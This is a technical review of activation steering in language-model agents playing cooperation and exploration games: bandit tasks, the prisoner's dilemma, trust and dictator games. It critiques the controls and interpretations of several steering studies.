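A search of preprints, but not blogs or forums, found no activation steering of policies trained for Overcooked or Hanabi, two standard tests of cooperation between trained agents. In Overcooked, two cooks must divide the work in a cramped kitchen without blocking each other. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so a hint helps only if the partner interprets it as intended. In both games, all players want the same result, so a vector that makes agents more generous has little to improve.

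## Making language-model agents explore more

The vectors in the maze and grid experiments pushed an agent towards a particular target, such as a corner or the upper route. Steering can also change how readily an agent commits to a choice, whatever the options are. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) introduced EAST, a method meant to keep a language model testing its options for longer before it settles on one.

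### A game with two buttons

In the task, a language model chooses between two buttons. Each press earns a random number of points, with an unknown average and a standard deviation of 10. The goal is to collect as many points as possible over 50 presses. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and use it to study the choice between exploring (pressing the less familiar button to learn about it) and exploiting (pressing the one that looks better).

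The model's weights stay the same throughout the game, so it learns only from its prompt, which grows each round to include its earlier replies and scores. It replies in the ReAct format, writing a short thought and then naming a button. Rahn and colleagues mainly used Mixtral-8x7B and repeated some tests on DBRX, both open models that are now well out of date.

The prompt told the model to explore enough to be fully confident about which button was better, but it usually settled on one after a few presses. Settling early was often reasonable when the buttons averaged 95 and 105 points, but when they averaged 99 and 101, the model often settled on the worse one. When both averaged 100, it still picked one and stayed with it. In one such run, it repeatedly wrote that it would check the other button occasionally, but kept pressing the same one.

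Rahn and colleagues call this overconfidence, and some arithmetic supports them. After one press of each button, the better button is ahead 76% of the time if the averages are 95 and 105, but only 56% of the time if they are 99 and 101. Even 25 presses of each would raise that 56% only to 76%, so an agent cannot justify much confidence within its 50 presses. However, an agent that chooses the wrong button loses only two points a round on average in the 99/101 game, and nothing when the averages are equal.

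### Measuring how undecided an agent is

Rahn and colleagues measure indecision by the entropy of the agent's action distribution, or action entropy:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and the sum runs over the actions. With two buttons at 50/50, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible value. At 95/5 it is −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05, or about 0.20. An agent that always chooses the same button has an entropy of zero.

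These probabilities are hard to read directly from the model, because it writes a whole thought before naming a button. The experimenters therefore generated 25 replies to the same prompt and counted the choices. This estimate is rough, since an agent that picks one button with 95% probability has about a 28% chance of naming it in all 25 replies. Averaged over many runs, though, entropy clearly fell, and rapidly, as the game went on, even when the buttons were identical.

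### Why raising the temperature is not equivalent

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of the next token, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Rahn and colleagues raised it until the model stopped producing replies with a readable choice, but its tendency to commit to one button barely changed.

Temperature adds randomness to the model's words, but many different wordings lead to the same button. To see when the model made its decision, the experimenters stopped it after each token of a thought and generated 20 continuations. In round 4 of one run, the words of the thought still influenced the choice. By round 17 they had no effect, so the model would pick the same button whatever it wrote first.

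The extra randomness affects every token. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and each has a 1% chance of making the reply incoherent. About 37% of replies would stay coherent. If the chance rises to 5%, fewer than 1% would, so replies can become incoherent well before the agent's decision starts to vary.

In a later experiment, the models answered with a single letter and wrote no thoughts. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose 100 times between two planets that each yielded gold on 25% of visits. At temperature zero, in 90% to 97% of runs, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time.

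Temperature did have a large effect when one planet yielded gold on 75% of visits and the other on 25%. In that case, a temperature of 2 reduced how often Gemini chose the better planet from 98% to 65%. Only around 2% of answers were invalid, too few to explain the resulting loss of gold, although Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to them. Gemini also left a planet after 32% of its successful visits, which suggests that it was choosing more randomly without exploring any better.

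### Building the entropy vector

The usual contrast pairs need two classes of example, but indecision comes in degrees. EAST therefore uses each decision's entropy as a weight.

Rahn and colleagues first recorded 65 runs of the game with equal averages, which gave them about 3,250 prompts. For each prompt they took the activation at the last token, when the model has read the whole history but has not yet begun its thought. They then estimated the entropy of the decision that followed. With z for the activation and h for the entropy in round t of run k, the steering vector is

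u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₖₜ (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ),

where z̄ₖ is the average activation in that run and Z is the sum of all the entropies.

For example, suppose a run has two rounds. In the first, the agent is at 50/50 (entropy h = 0.69) and its activation is (3, 1). In the second, it is at 95/5 (h = 0.20) and its activation is (1, 1). The average activation is (2, 1), so the deviations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their entropy-weighted sum is (0.49, 0), and dividing it by Z = 0.89 gives u = (0.55, 0). This vector points from the activation when the agent is decided to the activation when it is undecided.

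Subtracting the run's average is essential, and preliminary tests without it produced no working vectors. Entropies are never negative, so a plain weighted average would consist mostly of what the activations have in common. After the subtraction, each run contributes the covariance between entropy and activation, multiplied by the number of rounds. The vector therefore points the way the activations tend to move when the model becomes less certain.

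This also means the vector captures anything else that varies with entropy. Entropy is highest in the first few rounds, when the history is shortest, so part of the vector may represent "the game has only just begun" instead of uncertainty about the buttons. Adding either representation would make the agent explore more in this game, but the two could have different effects on an agent with a long history of conflicting results.

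To steer the model, the experimenters added βu to the activation at each token it generated, where β is the steering strength. They mostly used β = 2 at layer 16, near the middle of Mixtral.

### What steering changed

Rahn and colleagues tested the vector on 100 prompts from games with unequal averages. Steering raised action entropy substantially over a wide range of strengths before the replies became unreadable, while changing the temperature had a negligible effect. The sizes of the increases appear only in charts. Steering worked best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 16, and DBRX responded in much the same way. In complete games, steered Mixtral agents were much less likely to commit early.

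As a control, the experimenters shuffled the numbers in the vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction. The shuffled vector did not change the entropy. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, though matching the length is a looser control than the one in *SteerCheck*.

Steering also changed the uncertainty the model expressed. Given the same history, the unsteered model wrote that the latest result further justified its confidence in Button 2 and pressed it again. The steered model noted how variable both buttons were and tried Button 1. Across many replies, words such as "superior" and "reinforces" were typical of the unsteered model, and "variance" and "uncertainty" of the steered one.

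A steered agent could express more uncertainty and still explore without keeping track of what it had found. In a sample game that Rahn and colleagues print, the steered agent writes that Button 1 has never given it an extremely high score and cites 119.97 as the best result from Button 2, although its first press of Button 1 had earned 127.07. One transcript is not enough to show that steering causes such errors.

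A second version of the task, written to test transfer, had the model play two slot machines for dollars. Vectors from either version raised entropy in both, so they evidently don't depend on the word "button". But because the two prompts are otherwise almost identical, the test provides little evidence about whether the vectors would work on other kinds of decision.

The main gap is that Rahn and colleagues do not report whether steered agents earned more points. Higher entropy does not guarantee this, because an agent with the maximum entropy is just flipping a coin. In the game with averages of 95 and 105, here is what three simple strategies would earn over 50 presses:

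| Strategy | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Choose at random every time | 5,000 |
| Press each button once, then stay with the higher scorer | 5,125 |
| Press each button five times, then stay with the higher scorer | 5,177 |

The patient strategy performs best, followed by the hasty strategy and then random choice. A good explorer starts with high entropy and lowers it as evidence accumulates, but EAST adds the same vector in every round. An experimenter could reduce the vector's strength over time, but would have to decide in advance how long the agent should explore.

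### Later work on steering and exploration

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of EAST on newer models. The closest attempt is an undated research poster by Cohen, Malhotra and Hayes, *Can LLMs Understand Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks?*, which tested Llama 3 8B on a bandit task with five buttons. A classifier distinguished greedy from non-greedy choices using the model's activations, with over 90% accuracy in some layers, but adding the mean activation difference between the two kinds of choice did not steer the model.

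This does not refute EAST, because Cohen and colleagues built their vector differently. They took activations at the token that names the chosen button, after the model had already chosen. As in the grid experiment, these activations may encode which button the model chose without encoding what caused the choice.

A related study, *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026), was more successful. Five small open models listed animals, and they tended to do so in clusters, such as several farm animals followed by several sea animals. Leckie and colleagues found directions that become active just before a switch to a new cluster, and steering along them made switches more or less frequent. This supports the idea that models represent something like exploration internally, but the models received no rewards, so they had nothing to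 learn from exploring.

It is also unclear whether newer models need more entropy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested gathering evidence separately from drawing a conclusion. In its task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples the buttons for up to 15 rounds, then names the odd one out. With longer reasoning, several models drew the conclusion as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to sample.

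In that game the best policy is to keep sampling the button most likely to be the odd one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's choices barely depended on what it had seen, so making them more random would not have helped. Extended reasoning improved its sampling considerably, though across models it improved conclusions more than sampling.

Training is the main alternative to steering, and its effect depends on what it rewards. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on bandit games each improved models' play. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks made a small model, Qwen3-4B, explore less. When told to explore freely, it reached 18.8% of checkpoints, down from 28.5%.

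### From one explorer to a group

Agents that work together have to explore one another as well as their surroundings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to commit within a few rounds to one partner, often the worse one.

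In a larger test, ten agents each held a different passage of text, and answering a given question required only two of the passages. The agents could consult one another over five rounds. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to balance exploring and exploiting, they chose partners less well than agents that picked at random. Performance improved when an algorithm chose partners for them, with a bonus for those whose usefulness was still uncertain. This suggests that premature commitment hurts groups. However, the algorithm directs exploration to where information is lacking, which a fixed entropy vector doesn't do.

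The benefits of exploring may also go to other agents. If agents can see one another's results, one can test uncertain options while the rest wait and copy whatever works. Steering a single agent to explore could then help the group but leave that agent worse off, as steering a single agent did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Copying can also hurt a group of agents. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many of the others' past choices each of ten agents could see, without steering the agents themselves. Seeing more choices tended to raise the group's payoff in a bandit game, where one agent's discovery was useful to all. It lowered the payoff in a game where agents contributed to a common pot and mainly copied one another's low contributions.

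Higher entropy can undo coordination that a group already has. In the meeting game, two agents that each go left 95% of the time meet in about 90% of rounds. If steering raises each agent's entropy from 0.20 to the maximum of 0.69, they meet only half the time. If the agents instead need to avoid each other, the same change raises their success from about 10% to 50%.

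## Steering personality in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An entropy vector makes an agent less decided without favouring any option. In a social dilemma, experimenters usually want to favour cooperation, and they can try to do so by changing the agent's personality. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) steered a language model along the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then measured how the model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

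Research on people gives some reason to expect an effect. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes two studies of human players. In one, agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the traits that predicted choices were high openness and low neuroticism, and they did so only when the players had real stakes, which a language model playing for hypothetical prison sentences does not have.

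### The vectors and the game

Ong and colleagues used Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. To make the contrast pairs, they took neutral, unfinished prompts and put one of two sentences in front of each. One said that the model's personality was 100% agreeable, for example, and the other said 0%. They then applied PCA to the differences in activations, as Zou and colleagues do, and got one vector per layer for each trait.

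They multiplied these vectors by 3.5 and added them at every token the model generated, in the layers from the twentieth-last to the fifth-last. They chose 3.5 to maximise the effect. This strength isn't comparable to 3.5 at a single layer, because the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the additions accumulate.

The payoffs are years in prison, so lower is better. If both players cooperate, each serves 1 year, and if both defect, each serves 3. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves 5. Each game lasted ten rounds, but the prompts omitted this number, so the model could not plan to defect in the last round. Before each choice, the model received a summary of all earlier rounds and reasoned step by step.

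### Partners that never respond

In the first of three set-ups, the steered model played partners with fixed rules. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose at random, defecting with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Ong and colleagues calculated four rates, each against only one kind of partner. These are the medians:

| Rate | What it counts | Partner | Unsteered | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
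| Troublemaking | Defecting after the partner cooperated | Always cooperates | Above 0 | 0.00 |
| Exploitability | Cooperating although the partner defects | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness | Cooperating when the partner returns to cooperation after defecting | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation | Defecting in response to a defection | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Steering towards conscientiousness or openness also brought troublemaking down to zero, but agreeableness had the largest effect on the other three rates.

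The payoffs show what the added exploitability costs, although Ong and colleagues do not work it out. Cooperating with a defector means serving 5 years instead of 3, so each such choice costs 2 extra years. At a rate of 0.44, that is about 0.9 years a round, or around nine years over a game in which the unsteered model would have served 30. (This and the other calculations from the prison payoffs below are the author's own, and they treat medians as if they were averages.)

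The partner gains more than the model loses, because each time the model cooperates instead of defecting, a defecting partner goes free instead of serving 3 years. But always defecting against the agreeable model is still worse for the partner than always cooperating. The model defects in 56% of rounds against a partner that always defects, so that partner serves an average of 0.56 × 3, or about 1.7 years a round. A partner that always cooperates serves only 1, because the model then cooperates too. Steering therefore makes the model much easier to exploit but leaves the partner some incentive to cooperate.

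Against the random partner, the agreeable model cooperated 75% of the time both after a defection and after the partner returned to cooperation, so the partner's latest move seems to have made no difference. The unsteered model defected in both cases, much as GPT-4 did in the experiments by Akata and colleagues. Steering made the model more willing to cooperate but no more responsive to its partner's last move. The agreeable model may still have responded to the partner's overall record, because it cooperated least against the partner that always defected.

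"Forgiveness" is a generous name for cooperating with a random partner, whose next move doesn't depend on how the model treats it. If the partner defects with probability p, cooperating adds an average of 1 + p years to the model's sentence each round. Defecting every time is the best reply to all three partners in this set-up. Against a partner that plays tit for tat, a model that always cooperates would serve 10 years over ten rounds, and one that always defects would serve 27. Without a partner like that, the set-up could show how steering a model to cooperate lengthens its sentence, but not how it might shorten it.

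### One-word promises

In the second set-up, the players exchanged one word before each round, either "cooperate" or "defect". The partner first announced a randomly chosen move. The model then chose an announcement and a move, and the partner could change its move after hearing the announcement. An "altruistic" partner always played the move the model had announced, while a "selfish" one always defected. Ong and colleagues counted a lie whenever the model's move differed from its announcement.

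The unsteered model's median lying rate was 0.70. Steering towards agreeableness lowered it to 0.00 against the altruistic partner and 0.10 against the selfish one. Steering towards conscientiousness lowered it to 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. Ong and colleagues conclude that these traits promote honesty whatever the partner does.

The result has a simpler explanation. If a model announces "cooperate" in every round, it lies exactly when it defects. Any vector that makes it cooperate more will then also make it lie less, even if the vector has nothing to do with honesty. In a sample reply, the unsteered model announces cooperation as a bluff and then defects, which fits this explanation.

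Models that rarely lie can also receive very different prison terms. Against the selfish partner, a model can keep its word by announcing defection and defecting, which brings 3 years a round, or by announcing cooperation and cooperating, which brings 5. In one sample, the model steered towards conscientiousness writes that it will always cooperate, even with a partner that consistently defects. Splitting the lying rate by announcement would show how often steering led the model to keep its word in the way that brings 5 years. A stronger test would count how often the model announces "defect" when it is about to defect.

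### Two steered models

In the third set-up, the partner was also a steered language model, and the two exchanged announcements as before. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered players. This is the study's strongest evidence that steering can help a group.

Two players serve a combined minimum of 2 years a round, when both cooperate, and a maximum of 6. Because the agreeable pair served 60% less time than the unsteered pair, the unsteered pair must have served at least 5 years a round. At that level, both players can have cooperated in at most a quarter of rounds, so the unsteered players mostly defected. The agreeable pair served at most 2.4 years a round, so both of its players must have cooperated in at least 87% of rounds.

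The improvement was therefore large, but it started from nearly the worst possible result. Other models might have less to gain. In preliminary games between unsteered copies, Llama 3.1 8B had a median cooperation rate of 0.70, compared with 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B, and Mistral-Nemo fell in between. Two players who each cooperate 70% of the time, independently of each other, serve about 3.6 years a round in total, and perfect cooperation would cut that by only 45%.

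As in the earlier example of steering only one agent, the players' total prison time can fall at one player's expense. If one of two defectors becomes an unconditional cooperator, the total drops from 6 years a round to 5.

Ong and colleagues report individual scores, and the agreeable and conscientious players consistently had the worst ones. But each score is the difference between a player's years in prison and its partner's, so a player who serves 12 years while its partner serves 10 scores worse than one who serves 30 alongside a partner who also serves 30. The scores show that other players took advantage of the agreeable ones, but they don't show that the agreeable ones would have served less time without steering.

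Prompted personalities produce a similar pattern. *NetworkGames* (2025) assigned 16 personality types to copies of a small Llama model and paired them in the prisoner's dilemma. The "intuitive feeling" types cooperated with one another but also kept cooperating with "intuitive thinking" types, which exploited them.

### How far the controls go

Ong and colleagues compared each steered model with the unsteered one, with a model steered in the opposite direction, and with models steered along the other four traits. They had no random-vector control, but the other traits partly serve as one because their vectors came from the same procedure and had the same strength. They did not compare steering with telling the model to be agreeable, test whether the steered model remained coherent, or vary the steering strength in the main experiments. They also do not report the number of games behind each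 median, so it is difficult to tell how precise the medians are.

A coherence test would have been useful, because the sample replies contain mistakes about the payoffs. After a betrayal, the agreeable model cooperates again and writes that it is risking "an extra year" in prison, but cooperating with a defector adds 2 years to its sentence compared with defecting. The unsteered model also makes mistakes, such as predicting that it will serve 1 year if its bluff works, when it would go free. A few samples cannot show whether steering made the model's reasoning worse.

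The word "cooperate" may account for part of the effect. The prompts name the game and call its two moves "cooperate" and "defect", and an agreeableness vector might make the first word more attractive regardless of the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction in Llama 3 8B that controls this choice. Setting the activation's component along it, at one token and one layer, moved the model from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. They also found that three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves when asked for a move without reasoning, but this stopped when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Renaming the moves would be an easy way to check Ong and colleagues' results.

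Using a single payoff table is another weakness. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, and multiplied every penalty by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. Like changing the units from years to days, this should not affect a player who cares only about the penalties. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the scales, and Grok 4.20's varied by 64.

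Han and colleagues also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the larger scales, Claude cooperated 21 points more often under the cooperative description, but at the two smallest scales it cooperated 22 points less often. Qwen3 cooperated less under the cooperative description at every scale. The moves were called "Option A" and "Option B", so the models had to infer which was cooperative, and some may have got it wrong. The study used instructions rather than steering vectors, but a vector that strengthens the same disposition could be just as sensitive to how the game is presented.

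### Agreeableness with partners that reciprocate

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, test models against the partners that Ong and colleagues left out. They set personality through the prompt rather than activations, and had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play 100 ten-round games against each partner. The partners included the three simple ones, tit for tat, and grim trigger, which defects in every round after the other player's first defection.

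They also criticise Ong and colleagues for not measuring the model's personality before changing it. On a standard questionnaire, all three GPT models scored about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66. A model that starts near the top of the scale has little room to become more agreeable, though a questionnaire score may not predict how the model plays.

Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with partners that would have rewarded cooperation. With it set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with the random partner and the constant defector than under any other setting, and earned its lowest average payoff. GPT-5's cooperation with those partners rose less, so they exploited it less.

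The prompt describes a player with the top agreeableness score as "highly cooperative and trusting", which is close to an instruction to cooperate, so it is not very surprising that agreeableness mattered most. GPT-5's selective cooperation is more informative. At baseline, it often defected against tit for tat and grim trigger in the last round. When the prompt described GPT-5's own measured personality, its cooperation with both rose to nearly 100%, but its cooperation with the constant defector hardly changed. Making a model more agreeable therefore does not always make it easy to exploit. It is unknown whether this also holds for steering with an agreeableness vector, because Sakai and colleagues did not edit any activations.

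### Could steering produce tit for tat?

The obvious way out of the trade-off between cooperation and exploitability is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with partners that cooperate and defecting against those that don't. Tit for tat is the simplest version. Han and colleagues use a measure of reciprocity that distinguishes it from mere generosity. Write p with two subscripts for the probability of cooperating, where the first gives the agent's own previous move and the second its partner's. Then

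reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)].

Reciprocity measures how much an agent's move depends on its partner's last move, regardless of how generous the agent is. Tit for tat scores 1, while always cooperating and always defecting both score 0. Reciprocity was positive in four of the five models that Han and colleagues tested and negative in Qwen3. All five were more inclined to repeat their own previous move than to respond to their partner's.

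A fixed vector is poorly suited to raising reciprocity. Suppose an agent cooperates 95% of the time after its partner cooperates and 5% of the time after its partner defects, so its reciprocity is 0.90. If steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of cooperating in both cases, enough to raise the 5% to 50%, the 95% becomes 99.7% and reciprocity falls to about 0.50. The agent was already cooperating with cooperators, so nearly all the extra cooperation goes to defectors. In a real network, the same vector can have different effects after different histories, but nothing about how an agreeableness vector is built would make it increase cooperation with cooperators more than with defectors.

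Many unsteered models already cooperate conditionally, and steering them to be more agreeable could remove the retaliation that protects them from defectors. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best strategies. They tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked and sometimes forgave. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their three larger models, which always cooperated with copies of themselves, largely stopped cooperating when they played the smaller, defecting Llama.

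A more promising approach is to apply the vector only when the partner deserves it. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) makes steering conditional by using two vectors. The method measures how closely the current activation aligns with a condition vector, which represents a feature of the situation, such as a request for adult content. If the alignment passes a threshold, the method adds a behaviour vector, such as one for refusing. Some later methods, reviewed in *GAPS* (2026), use a trained probe to adjust the strength gradually instead of switching the vector on or off.

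For tit for tat, the method would use the condition vector to detect whether the partner had just cooperated, then add the agreeableness vector if so and subtract it if not. The necessary information appears to be available. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe distinguished a history of cooperation from a history of defection with perfect accuracy at every layer, although Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used only uniform histories, which are easy to tell apart. There seems to be no published test of this kind of steering for conditional cooperation.

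In a game with labelled moves, ordinary code could read the partner's last move and switch the vector on or off, or play tit for tat without a language model. Detecting defection from activations would be useful where moves aren't labelled, such as in a negotiation in which the partner quietly withholds something it promised.

Models also misjudge their partners. Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, interrupted a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked what kind of partner it was facing and what it would do. Its answer about the partner tended to change before its answer about its own move. Against tit for tat, the model ended almost half of its rounds with the wrong answer about its partner. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook its partner for one that always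 defects, and kept defecting when cooperating would have led the partner to cooperate again.

A steering method that responds only to the last move would not need to identify the partner's strategy, but it would still be vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake. Some forgiveness solves this, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) constructs a vector for that trait. But too much forgiveness lets the partner gain by defecting. With the prison payoffs, a partner that always defects against an agent that forgives each defection with probability g serves an average of 3(1 − g) years a round, compared with 1 year for a partner that always cooperates. The partner does better by defecting once g exceeds two-thirds. Ong and colleagues' agreeable model was above this threshold, cooperating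 after 75% of a random partner's defections.

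## Steering altruism and forgiveness in economic games

A model steered towards agreeableness may share more, trust more, forgive more or just avoid conflict, and the years in prison it gets in a prisoner's dilemma don't show which. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried to separate these traits. They built one vector for altruism, another for forgiveness, and two more for how altruistic or forgiving a model expects other players to be. They also compared what the steered model wrote with what it chose, and the two often didn't match.

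### Building the altruism vector

Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model that is now outdated. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving, helping co-workers and volunteering, then collected replies to each dilemma under ten instructions, five calling for altruism and five for self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang used a matched pair to compute the vector only if the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50.

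The vector is the mean difference in activations at layer 20 of 28. Each activation is averaged over every token of a reply, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used only the activation at the answer letter. Averaging avoids the risk of encoding the letter instead of its meaning, but it also means that the vector comes mostly from prose. A reply about volunteering can contain a hundred words of moral reasoning without any decision to give something up.

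The wording of the instructions also matters. The altruistic instructions call for helping regardless of the cost to oneself and without expecting anything back. The self-interested ones are fairly mild. One stresses "reciprocity and fair exchange" and recommends helping when both sides benefit, and another suggests protecting one's own time and resources. The vector therefore points partly from conditional help to unconditional help, which makes it a worrying vector to add to an agent that should cooperate only as long as its partner does.

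### Six games and three measures

In each of six games, Qwen played one side, named its choice and briefly justified it.

| Game | Qwen's choice | The other player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give away | Has no move |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send; the sum triples on the way | Decides how much to send back |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100 | Accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing |
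| Overfishing | How many fish to take, up to 100 | Chooses at the same time; the stock collapses if the total exceeds 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | Chooses at the same time |
| Apology | How much, up to $100, to pay someone it has cost $100 | Has no move |

The Dictator Game gives the clearest measure of generosity. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that the recipient in this game cannot retaliate, while the second player in the Ultimatum Game can refuse a poor offer. A selfish player might therefore offer a large share in the Ultimatum Game just to avoid a refusal. A gift in the Dictator Game still has more than one possible motive, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and self-image.

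Sun and Zhang scored each reply in three ways. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic the whole reply was, including the justification, and extracted the choice, such as the number of dollars given. The third score is the projection of the activation a onto the vector x (the inner product ⟨a, x⟩), which measures how far the activation lies in the altruistic direction.

The projection is useful for studying prompts. When an instruction encouraged altruism, both the projection and the rating went up. This is a modest test because, although the games were new, the instructions appear to be the ones used to produce the vector. When an instruction encouraged self-interest, both scores stayed close to their values without an instruction. Either Qwen is selfish by default, or the opposite direction of this vector does not represent selfishness.

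For steering, the projection proves nothing. Adding βx to the activation changes the projection to

⟨a + βx, x⟩ = ⟨a, x⟩ + β‖x‖²,

so at the layer of the edit it rises with the steering strength β whether or not the later layers respond. Evidence that steering works has to come from the text and the choices.

### From 15 dollars to 55

Without steering, Qwen gave $15 on average in the Dictator Game. At a steering strength of 3, it gave as much as $55, which is more than an equal split. Offers also rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games. The judge's ratings rose fastest in the prisoner's dilemma, but this mostly reflects how often the model cooperated, because the game has only two moves and doesn't allow small increases in generosity.

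The Dictator Game cannot show a gain for the group, because the two players always share $100 and the extra $40 only moves from one to the other. Among the games with amounts of money, generosity increases the total only in the Trust Game, where each dollar sent is tripled.

Negative steering worked poorly. It made the model's choices slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths the amounts offered in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions, so subtracting one does not produce the other.

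Damage to the model could also explain the reversal. A player that picks a number from 0 to 100 at random gives $50 on average. Since Qwen started at $15, anything that disrupts its choice will tend to raise its gifts, whichever way the vector points. The $55 result could have the same cause. Steering with a random vector of the same size would help to test this, but the study doesn't include that control. The wording of Qwen's replies does suggest that positive steering had a more specific effect. In the Dictator Game, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per reply at strength 3, compared with 0.02 times without steering.

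At a steering strength of −3, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply, up from 0.2. So the model was writing more like someone who wants to keep the money, even though its gifts were rising again at these strengths.

The replies deteriorated at both extremes of steering strength. They became more alike, switched between English and Chinese, and sometimes gave reasons that did not match the final choice. With strong positive steering, they also became grandiose. Sun and Zhang tested strengths from −5 to 5 but based most of their analysis on −3 to 3. Their automatic coherence score may miss some of the deterioration, because they instructed the judge to ignore whether an answer was correct or logical. A reply that gave reasons for keeping everything and then gave away half could still score well.

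### When the words change more than the choice

In the Apology Game, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only 50%.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because ratings and dollars are different scales, so a tripled rating need not correspond to a tripled payment. The maximum payment is $100, so a payment could triple only if it started at $33 or less. A steering strength of 5 is also outside the range in which the replies stayed reasonably coherent.

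The forgiveness experiments provide better evidence because there the words and choices moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built the forgiveness vector in the same way, with instructions that favoured either second chances or caution after a betrayal. They tested it at strengths from −3 to 3 in eight situations:

- two Trust Games in which the partner had returned nothing before, with or without an apology;
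- three repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the partner had defected, and in two of them had then apologised or cooperated twice to rebuild trust;
- a game in which the partner had taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make it lose $15;
- a choice between two partners for a Trust Game, one with a good record and one with a bad record;
- a choice of how to divide $100 between two partners, one of which had returned half of the tripled money before and the other nothing.

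Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness rating in every game. But in the Trust Games, the punishment game and the choice between partners, the model's choices became less forgiving as the steering strength increased.

In the Trust Game, the unsteered model tended to sympathise with its partner's difficulties and dwell on what it could gain by investing. With strong forgiveness steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent only around $30. The judge rated these replies as highly forgiving, even though the partner received less than it did without steering.

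This makes sense if the vector mainly captures how people write about forgiveness. Advice on repairing a relationship often recommends small steps, and a model steered towards that kind of writing may act in the same way. The way the vector was built encourages this, because it averages over whole replies that GPT-4.1-mini chose to keep. It is therefore likely to be good at producing prose that GPT-4.1-mini rates highly.

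However, some of these choices are hard to classify as forgiving or unforgiving. In the choice between partners, the bad record came from games with other players, so the model had nothing to forgive, and picking the reliable partner was sensible. The punishment game is a clearer failure, because a forgiving player would keep its $5. Sun and Zhang don't explain that result.

The Trust Game result also complicates the idea that steering a model to be kind makes it easy to exploit. A partner that keeps everything gains three dollars for each dollar the model sends, so it earns less from the steered model, which sounds more forgiving but sends less. An honest partner loses too. If the unsteered model would have sent $50, sending $30 instead costs the pair $40, because each dollar sent adds two dollars to their combined earnings. Anyone who judged the steered agent by its messages would overestimate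 its trust, which matters in groups that talk before they act, because other agents may plan around those messages.

In Ong and colleagues' announcement games, words could also differ from moves, but the experimenters counted the mismatches directly. It would be useful to do the same here by counting how often a reply promises trust but the amount sent is small.

### What the model expects of others

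Sun and Zhang built their last two vectors from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about other people, one for their generosity and one for their willingness to forgive. To test the vectors, they had the model predict how much the other player in the games would give it, instead of deciding how much to give.

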